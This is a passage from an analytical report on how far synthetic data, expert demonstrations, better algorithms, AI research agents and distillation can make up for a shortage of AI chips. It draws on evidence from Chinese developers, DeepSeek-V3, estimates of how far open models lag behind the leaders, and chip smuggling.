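Reading the source page takes about as much compute as writing the new text. For a small model, rewriting the data can take far more compute than training. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite 164,000 web documents 32 times each for a model with 300 million parameters. Writing the new text took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly ten times as much as training the small model for 16 passes on the original 200 million tokens.

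In return, the rewritten text had the same effect as 1.48 times as much real text. This multiple rose to 1.64 when the researchers joined all the versions of a document into one long text, and to 1.80 when they instead inserted generated explanations between parts of the original. These methods are useful when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, but they are a poor trade-off when chips are scarce.

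Producing synthetic text takes much less compute if a small model can write it for a large one. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that using a model with more than 1 billion parameters brought little extra benefit for most kinds of rewriting. In the Meta study, models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training text. For a model with as many active parameters as Beam, a token from a 1-billion-parameter writer would take 1.4% as much compute to write as to train on. If such text really made training several times faster, it would save far more compute than it used. The developer could also reuse it in later runs.

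In the 2026 study, results were best when synthetic text made up 60% to 80% of the mixture, about twice the share that the Meta study recommends for rewritten text, but web text was still important for common sense and variety of language. Some of the gain can be achieved without a larger model. In their earlier study, Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-parameter model on real text mixed with text from another model of the same size, and the new model did better than the one that had generated the text. This approach still requires training two models and generating the extra text.

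### Expert demonstrations and training environments

Web text contains plenty of finished work but few records of how people do it. A finished financial model, for example, doesn't show the steps and mistakes behind it. Developers now pay experts to supply the missing records. Forethought writes that OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, a data supplier, has shifted from ordinary online workers towards specialists. It and its rival Surge AI each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion by 2025, apparently mostly from large AI companies.

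Demonstrations are a promising substitute for compute because a small number can teach a model a specific skill with little compute. For example, InstructGPT's very large gain in following instructions came from human demonstrations and ratings. A developer with money and skilled staff but few chips could pay for similar data in coding, engineering or finance. But such gains are often narrow, so the developer would have to buy data for each skill separately. Rivals with more chips can also hire experts.

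Every new training environment adds to the demand for chips, because the model has to attempt its task many times and each attempt uses compute. An environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a program or booking a trip on a copy of a website, with a way to check the result. Companies such as Mechanize build these environments from real software.

Forethought expects creating better training data to take more compute as models match human experts. People can still set problems that are harder to solve than to check, and reinforcement learning can then produce solutions better than any human demonstration. Where this isn't possible, a model has to think for longer to produce examples better than those it learned from. Either way, a developer that has used up the available human expertise needs compute to create better data.

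## Evidence from AI companies: can researchers replace the compute used for experiments?

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to train models to learn which ideas work. A shortage of chips can therefore slow the search for algorithms that would make up for the shortage. The search slows less if a company can replace experiments with more or better researchers.

Experiments account for most of the compute that AI companies use for research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of this compute for final training runs, which produce the released models. Companies use the rest to test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Copying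 other companies' methods doesn't remove the need for this compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with much less compute than the leaders, still spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

AI research relied heavily on equipment even before the current boom. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021. Its results imply that a company's research, if done with deep learning, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering.

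### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* infers the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover 27 company-years. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wants to do, which gives the equation

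ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The constant can differ between companies, since some may simply be more productive than others.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose even faster than the relative price fell. The equation gives a σ of 2.58, so each halving in the relative price of compute went with a sixfold rise in compute per employee. On this estimate, researchers are good substitutes for chips.

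But as companies train larger models, they may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. Using this measure reverses the result, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell.

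Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company doubles its staff, and its research and training compute both grow 12-fold. Compute per employee has risen sixfold, so σ looks like 2.58. But a full-size experiment now takes 12 times as much compute, so it costs six times as much relative to a wage. The company can run only as many of these experiments as before, which is half as many per employee. A sixfold price rise has therefore halved use per employee, which puts σ at about 0.4. With the real data, this second method gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

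This second estimate is very weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant. The equation also controls for training compute, and research compute is always a third of that, so only headcount can vary. The estimate near zero therefore shows only that, at a given level of training compute, headcount changed little with the relative price of chips.

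The ratio of compute for experiments to compute for final runs doesn't affect either estimate unless it changes over time. The later figures for OpenAI imply that experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, which is 27 times the assumed ratio, although the two sources may count different things.

The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. Companies may also have bought more compute because they saw that larger models worked better, rather than because compute had become cheaper. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89.

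The table shows how many researchers a company would need to keep up its research after losing compute, as a multiple of its current number. It uses the equal-weights formula from the introduction.

| Estimate | σ | Compute falls by half | Compute falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 2.58 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | 2.1 | 24 |
| Full-size experiments | About 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

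The last row looks worse for a developer short of chips than it is, because it applies to experiments at the scale of the developer's own largest model. A developer that loses 90% of its chips and also makes its largest training run 90% smaller can run as many full-size experiments as before. It runs short of compute for these experiments only if it tries to match the leader's training runs. However, a developer that scales down can test its methods only on smaller models, and some of the largest past gains in efficiency grew with scale.

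How well researchers can replace compute depends as much on the weight given to each as on σ. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. If σ is 1, this implies a weight of 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on researchers. Making up for a 90% loss of compute would then take more than 200 times as many researchers. With equal weights, it would take ten times as many. The 0.7 and 0.3 weights rest on one person's guess.

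### How much compute past discoveries took

Another approach is to examine the experiments behind methods developers now use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them, and added up the compute for all the models trained in each paper.

Experiments for many of the 36 innovations took very little compute. Those in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its full speed could repeat them in a little over a day. Nine of the innovations took almost no total compute because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers didn't need to train whole models. Some of these nine still need many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a way of spreading training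 across chips, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

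This conclusion is plausible for published ideas, but the study excludes innovations that companies keep secret and training after pretraining. Its figures also leave out the compute used for failed experiments and for later tests on larger models. If nine ideas fail for every one that works, and each takes the same compute to test, the search takes ten times the compute reported for the successful one. Researchers with less compute, however, would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

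Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer brought by far the largest gain, and researchers could easily have developed it under the eight-chip limit.

The compute used for each innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none, while the computing speed that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP, or about a month on 1,000 H100s at 40% of full speed. A company with tens of thousands of chips could still run many such projects, but most universities could not. However, researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, so the minimum needed could be rising more slowly.

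### What happens if compute grows more slowly

The importance of experiments also affects forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues, whose estimate of algorithmic progress from METR's task lengths appears above, also modelled what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experimental and training compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the task lengths that AI can handle.

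They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute starts to grow more slowly around 2028. AI would then complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, four years later than if the past trend continued. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on that trend.

These delays depend on the assumption that compute is the only input to research. The supporting experiments, on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, test how task length rises with training compute, not whether progress in algorithms needs compute. In an appendix, the researchers add human labour as a second input, with a σ of 1. The delays then shrink if labour keeps growing quickly while growth in compute slows.

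In the same model, a fixed stock of chips could badly hurt a developer that had to discover all its methods itself. If β = 1 and efficiency was tripling every year when the developer's compute stopped growing, efficiency would then rise by the same absolute amount each year. After five years it would be 6.5 times its starting level, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling. The loss was much smaller in the earlier calculation for a developer with frozen compute because that developer kept up with everyone else's methods. Access to published research therefore matters a great deal to a developer with few chips.

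### AI researchers can use experiments more efficiently

Better researchers can also save compute by choosing more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. It gave models and human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or pretraining a language model. Each model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for every participant. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

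In total, 24 experts attempted the tasks, and each model was compared with the best human attempt on each one. If the best expert used 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model used 20, the model's compute multiplier would be 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average human run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

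This kind of improvement helps whatever the value of σ, because it multiplies the compute itself. With a multiplier of 2.3, a company could get the same results from 43% of the experimental compute. But the test measured time on one chip, not the number of chips needed. Researchers who run experiments one after another can learn from each result before planning the next, while a large cluster runs many experiments at once. A multiplier of 2.3 in the test may therefore not make up for having fewer than half as many chips.

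The models' advantage was also much smaller in the quality of their final results. Opus 5.5 mostly reached the experts' results sooner, without going far beyond them. It averaged 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Progress on this measure has not sped up.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, so 40 hours on one chip may not be enough to invent something new.

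Real research is also less clearly defined than these tasks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant. The tasks also specified the problem, so the results don't show how well AI can decide what to study. Even experts sometimes disagree about that. In 2026, Anthropic built a test called TASTE from experts' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals, and it estimates that other human researchers agree with those choices 77% of the time. If AI chose problems badly, a company that let it set the research agenda could waste much of the compute it saved on individual experiments.

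### Who gains from AI researchers

Chip controls limit how many AI researchers a company can run, though not how many people it can hire. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers is proportional to the compute set aside to run them. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips can run a tenth of the experiments and, with equally efficient models, a tenth as many AI researchers. Once AI does nearly all the research, that developer's total research effort is a tenth of the leader's for every value of σ, because both inputs are a tenth as large. Its progress may be more than a tenth of the leader's, since researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

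AI agents that do research already account for a noticeable share of the cost of experiments. An average Opus 5.5 run used $182 worth of AI agents and 40 hours of chip time, which cost $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. The price of the agents includes the seller's overheads and profit, so it doesn't show how many chips they used. The agents' share of the cost would be much lower in a large experiment, because a training run a thousand times bigger doesn't take a thousand times as much planning.

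Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether extra thinking could replace experimental compute by making Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, though the 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no gain. The total cost rose by 53%. With experiments this small, the extra thinking was probably a poor use of money, but it could be worthwhile before a large training run.

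The quality of the available models matters too. The two best open-weight models in the test, which anyone can download, were China's GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, with multipliers of 0.59 and 0.45. A developer using GLM 5.3 would get about a quarter as much from each hour of experiments as one using Opus 5.5. If it also had a tenth as many chips, the gap in experimental compute would grow from tenfold to 39-fold. Letting its best human experts choose the experiments instead would reduce the gap to 23-fold. If the developer could also use Opus 5.5, the gap would return to tenfold.

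A developer with few chips could progress faster than any company does today if it had enough superhuman AI researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of these researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold before compute became the limit. By the same formula, a developer with a tenth of the compute could reach about three times the original pace. A compute threshold would then go out of date much sooner, even if the developer stayed far behind a leader with the same AI researchers and more compute.

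If AI systems doing research improved their successors quickly enough, the leading company could extend its lead without buying more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by 15%. Claims by Anthropic's engineers imply a recent gain of about 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate. That calculation leaves out improvements in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that, with these included, a fully automated company could pass the threshold, but one still spending a third of its research budget on people might not.

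### Measuring the elasticity directly

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls their earlier results inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Running the experiment with AI agents instead of people would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice as much of both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, also argues that experiments would add more than further analysis of the existing data.

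Doubling compute is too small a change to reveal much about σ. By the equal-weights formula, twice the compute with the same staff would raise research output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell these gains apart. Ten times the compute would multiply output by 1.8 at the lower σ and by 4.6 at the higher. For export controls, the most useful question is how much progress a team would make with a tenth of its compute. The formula gives 18% of its current progress at the lower σ and 46% at the higher.

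Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. There are no public figures for spending on running models, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Spending shares indicate how much weight each input has, so publishing them would show whether the Gemini researcher's guess is typical.

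TasteVal already has most of what a first experiment would need. Researchers could vary the hours of chip time and the amount of AI thinking separately and see which combinations reach the same score. At the price of the Opus 5.5 runs, a thousand attempts would cost less than $300,000. But the results would cover only experiments on a single chip. Only companies with large clusters could check whether they hold for the experiments that use most of the compute.

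## The record of Chinese developers working with fewer chips

Since October 2022, Chinese companies have built language models under American export controls while American companies have bought more and more chips. This is the largest real test of whether developers can replace missing compute, but it is not a controlled experiment, because smugglers got around the rules, Chinese companies rented chips abroad, and developers in both countries read much of the same research.

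Chinese companies also had less money. Their AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285 billion in the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists both capital and compute as constraints on Chinese developers. DeepSeek's chief executive disagreed in DeepSeek's case, saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The size of the compute shortage matters more than its cause when judging how far data and algorithms can replace computing power.

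### The gap in chips

Researchers count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. By this measure, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group expects the ratio to peak at seven to one in 2027 if American policy stays fairly permissive. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one.

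These figures are close, but they measure different things. Epoch AI sorts chips by country, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts toward neither the US nor the Chinese total. Rhodium Group compares chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total in two ways. Adding up legal shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented chips gives 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and working backwards from how much AI Chinese people and companies use gives 2.8 million. The second estimate relies heavily on guesswork, so the close match is partly luck.

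A national total is also a poor guide to the largest training run one company can carry out. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times that capacity.

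At the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3, the Horinger site could repeat that model's training in 16 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the largest today, would take Horinger seven months and Colossus 2 about two weeks. A Chinese company with the whole Horinger site to itself could still attempt a very large run, but could not easily repeat it if it failed.

### The gap in ability

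*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model first reached a given score to when a developer released the parameters of a model with the same score for download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its parameters were released on November 4, 2026. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The "three-month lag" therefore depends partly on the date of the measurement.

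Having plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a leading model either. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, but its Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on the same date.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index since January 2026. Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), matched the cybersecurity performance of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, while earlier open models were six to ten months behind.

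The measured lag depends on the choice of tests, even within one study. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

Each of these lags is the time between two public releases. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag could be longer.

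### The lag that the chip shortage predicts

Suppose that American companies have seven times the compute of Chinese ones, that methods improve threefold a year and that compute grows fourfold a year on both sides. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and the formula for a developer trailing a moving leader gives an expected lag of ln 7 / ln 12, or 0.78 years (about nine months).

Effective compute grows only 1.9-fold in three months, so a three-month lag explains only a 1.9-fold gap in compute. Something else must explain the remaining factor of 7/1.9, or about 3.7. The table shows the same calculation, which is original to this report, for the other lags and for faster progress in methods.

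| Measured lag | Evidence | Unexplained factor if methods improve 3-fold a year | If they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general tests | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | Average since January 2026 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 6.5 months | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 9 months | Tests with private questions | 1.1 | 0.4 |

A value below 1 means that Chinese developers are further behind than their shortage of chips predicts. Whether the size of the lag needs any explanation beyond that shortage depends mostly on which estimate of the lag is correct. The shortage alone is enough to account for the lag measured on private tests.

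### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example of Chinese efficiency is DeepSeek-V3, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the first export controls. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or slightly worse. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats the ratio of these two figures as an 11-fold gain in efficiency.

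Three methods did much of the work.

- **A mixture of experts.** DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.
- **Multi-head latent attention.** A Transformer normally stores a long list of numbers for every earlier token in a text so that later tokens can refer back to it. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version instead. In the previous model, DeepSeek-V2, it cut the memory needed by more than 93%. This mainly saves memory when the model is generating text.
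- **Mixed-precision training.** DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The chips can process these up to twice as fast and have half as much data to move.

The mixture of experts explains nearly all of the difference in chip hours. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule its training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama took 11.5 times as much. Dividing each total by its chip hours gives about 330 trillion useful operations a second per chip for DeepSeek and 340 trillion for Meta. DeepSeek therefore saved chip time by doing less arithmetic rather than by doing it faster. Its 8-bit numbers and careful engineering probably made up for the slower links between its chips. This calculation makes DeepSeek's figure for chip hours believable, although some critics doubted that it had used so few.

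The 11-fold ratio is still a poor measure of how much more efficient Chinese developers are. It largely compares two designs that were open to everyone, because Google researchers had published a mixture of experts for language models in 2017 and Meta still chose a dense design. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* instead adopts a figure of about 7 for the mixture of experts, from an experiment that held compute per token constant. A smaller DeepSeek model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, which is only a 2.5-fold gain.

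DeepSeek-V3 also came out five months after Llama 3.1. If methods improve threefold a year, those five months alone would account for a factor of 1.6. The chip hours leave out the experiments that led to each model.

DeepSeek-V3 was not especially close to the frontier either. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, puts it 9.8 months behind the first closed model with the same score. The American advantage in compute at the time was somewhere between threefold and eightfold, and the formula predicts a lag of 5 to 10 months for an advantage of that size. A shortage of chips could therefore explain the whole lag, even though DeepSeek trained a good model with little compute.

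Export controls had also not yet cut off China's supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly slowed-down versions such as the H800 and H20.

### Chinese models in 2026

Chinese developers have since concentrated on reducing the computing power and memory their models need to run. Within about a year, multi-head latent attention spread from DeepSeek to Moonshot and other companies. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which stores its numbers in a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit formats, needs a tenth of the memory its predecessor needed to run. Such savings free chips for training and reduce the computing power needed for the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

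The larger V4-Pro performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in some respects. Opus costs 11 times as much per input token and 28 times as much per output token. This doesn't show that V4-Pro needs 11 to 28 times less compute, because Anthropic may charge a larger profit margin. The price difference is also much smaller for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

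Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active on each token, according to a report by Wen Zhou (2026) on the Chinese technology site ITHome. Training it therefore takes nearly three times as much arithmetic as training DeepSeek-V3 on the same amount of text. To save compute on long documents, Moonshot replaced some of the attention layers with sparse ones, which use only part of the earlier text.

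*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot built the model by giving its predecessor, Kimi K3, substantially more reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, so the company cut its lag by a month, partly by using more compute. This is evidence of clever methods, but also that a Chinese developer could still find more chips.

### The claim of a fourfold to sevenfold advantage

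Azhar and Petrovic (2026), who write for the newsletter Exponential View, visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories in a week. In their essay *Inside the Chinese AI labs where America’s AI controls created its toughest competition*, they conclude that Chinese laboratories get 4 to 7 times as much ability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the United States had three times China's compute in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. At the end of 2025, China had about as much as the United States had two years earlier. They assume that half of China's compute goes to serving users, which leaves Chinese developers with roughly as much for training as American developers had in mid-2023. By the Chinchilla law, Chinese models should then be at least two years behind. DeepSeek puts the actual lag at three to six months, and CAISI,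 the American government's AI testing centre, puts it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the shorter lag to efficiency.

The prediction of two years is the weak point because it assumes that training methods stay the same. A Chinese developer in late 2025 also had the methods developed since mid-2023. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of 16 over those two and a half years, which is more than the advantage that Azhar and Petrovic found. Their figure could be correct without showing that Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones, who had the new methods too.

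Given this shared progress, an eightfold gap in compute predicts a ten-month lag. If the actual lag is eight months, a factor of only 1.5 is left to explain. The factor is 2.3 if the lag is six months and 4.3 if it is three. Only the three-month lag supports a figure in their range.

The gap in training compute would be larger than eightfold if Chinese companies spend half their compute serving users and American ones spend much less. But American companies serve far more users now than in 2023, the year Azhar and Petrovic chose for comparison. Their estimate of Chinese use may also be too high. They estimate about 9,000 trillion tokens a month in February 2026, but the official Chinese figure for March is more than 140 trillion a day, or about 4,300 trillion for the month.

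The visits to the laboratories gave better evidence of real efficiency. Chinese developers compete fiercely, publish most of their methods and quickly adopt one another's. Several told the visitors that they accept a change only if it raises efficiency by at least 20%. Eight changes of 20% each would together raise efficiency 4.3-fold if they were independent, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their effects would overlap.

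However, when Chinese developers publish a method, they also give it to American developers, who don't share their own secret methods in return. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances spread quickly between the two countries, and that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 gives strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek was far less efficient than Microsoft, which also suggests that China had no such advantage. But their data end in March 2025, so they wouldn't show a newer one.

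### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

Chinese developers may have more compute than the ratio of seven implies. Only chips missing from that ratio can help explain the remaining factor, because the calculation already includes the others.

Chip smuggling is large and hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in court cases and press investigations of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Because much smuggling goes unnoticed, the report's median estimate is higher, at 660,000, or about a third of all China's compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) had estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

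China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although the trade records of two countries often disagree for innocent reasons.

If smuggling is at the top of the estimated range and the ratio of seven assumes only the median, China has 50% more compute than the ratio implies. The American advantage would fall from seven to 4.7, and the factor that a three-month lag leaves unexplained would fall from 3.8 to 2.5. Smuggling could therefore explain a good part of the puzzle, but probably not all of it.

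The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is even less certain. A company can train a model in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia without importing any chips, and this was largely legal until an American rule of November 2026. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Chinese companies rent foreign compute equal to about a million H100s, and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, which is wide because cloud companies don't publish the amount.

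A million H100s would be 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. If all of them were outside the United States and China, Epoch AI's shares for the two countries would not include them. Chinese companies would then have 15% of the world's compute instead of 10%, and American companies would have 4.8 times as much as Chinese ones. The expected lag would fall from more than nine months to less than eight, and the factor left by a three-month lag would fall to 2.6. At the top of the range, Chinese companies would have more compute than American ones, which is hard to believe given how strongly they complain of a shortage.

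Chinese-made chips account for much less. Huawei, the main supplier, had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. Each does about 0.76 times as much work as an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s, close to the median estimate for smuggling. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. But Huawei's main chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's.

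Epoch AI's figure of 10% already includes these chips. Even if that figure left out a fifth of Huawei's 910C sales, China's compute would be only about 7% higher, using the median estimate of smuggling. Huawei matters more for the future, when its chips might replace foreign ones that China can no longer get. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, largely because export controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China.

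### Tests that make followers look better

A company that trails the leaders knows which tests they have made famous and can collect training data that resembles those tests. Its models then score well on them without being equally good at other tasks. This would explain why open models are closer to the leaders on public tests than on private ones.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's rank can depend heavily on the measure. On an index of standard tests from the company Artificial Analysis, it scored 55 in October 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Agent Arena ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions, counting signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model in that ranking after more than 17,500 sessions, but came 13th overall. Such rankings often list several versions of one company's model, so 13th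 place may exaggerate the difference.

Cybersecurity tests can instead understate what a developer can do, because developers sometimes weaken this ability on purpose. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing working attacks before releasing it, so a low score on these tests would be weak evidence of the company's ability. There is no sign that Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3, but six to seven months is still better read as the lag in cybersecurity than as a general one.

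A reasonable range for the overall lag is therefore four to six and a half months. If the United States has five to seven times as much compute, allowing for some uncounted chips, a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 is left to explain. Real efficiency probably accounts for some of it.

Chinese developers may also have made some of their progress by training on the outputs of American rivals' models. In 2026 Anthropic named this practice, called distillation, as one reason Chinese laboratories had kept up, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That share shows that China has the talent to make its own advances, but it doesn't measure how much its developers saved by learning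 from other companies' models.

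## Learning from other developers' models: distillation and open weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If a model's maker has published its parameters, a developer can also download them and train the model further. Both methods let a developer with few chips benefit from computing that someone else has already paid for.

### How a student learns from a teacher

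A language model gives every possible next token a probability. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. In the original form of distillation, which dates from 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. It therefore learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text, which shows only the word that somebody wrote.

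Companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't reveal its full probabilities. As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation now usually means collecting a stronger model's written answers and training the student to predict them. These answers are synthetic text from another company's model.

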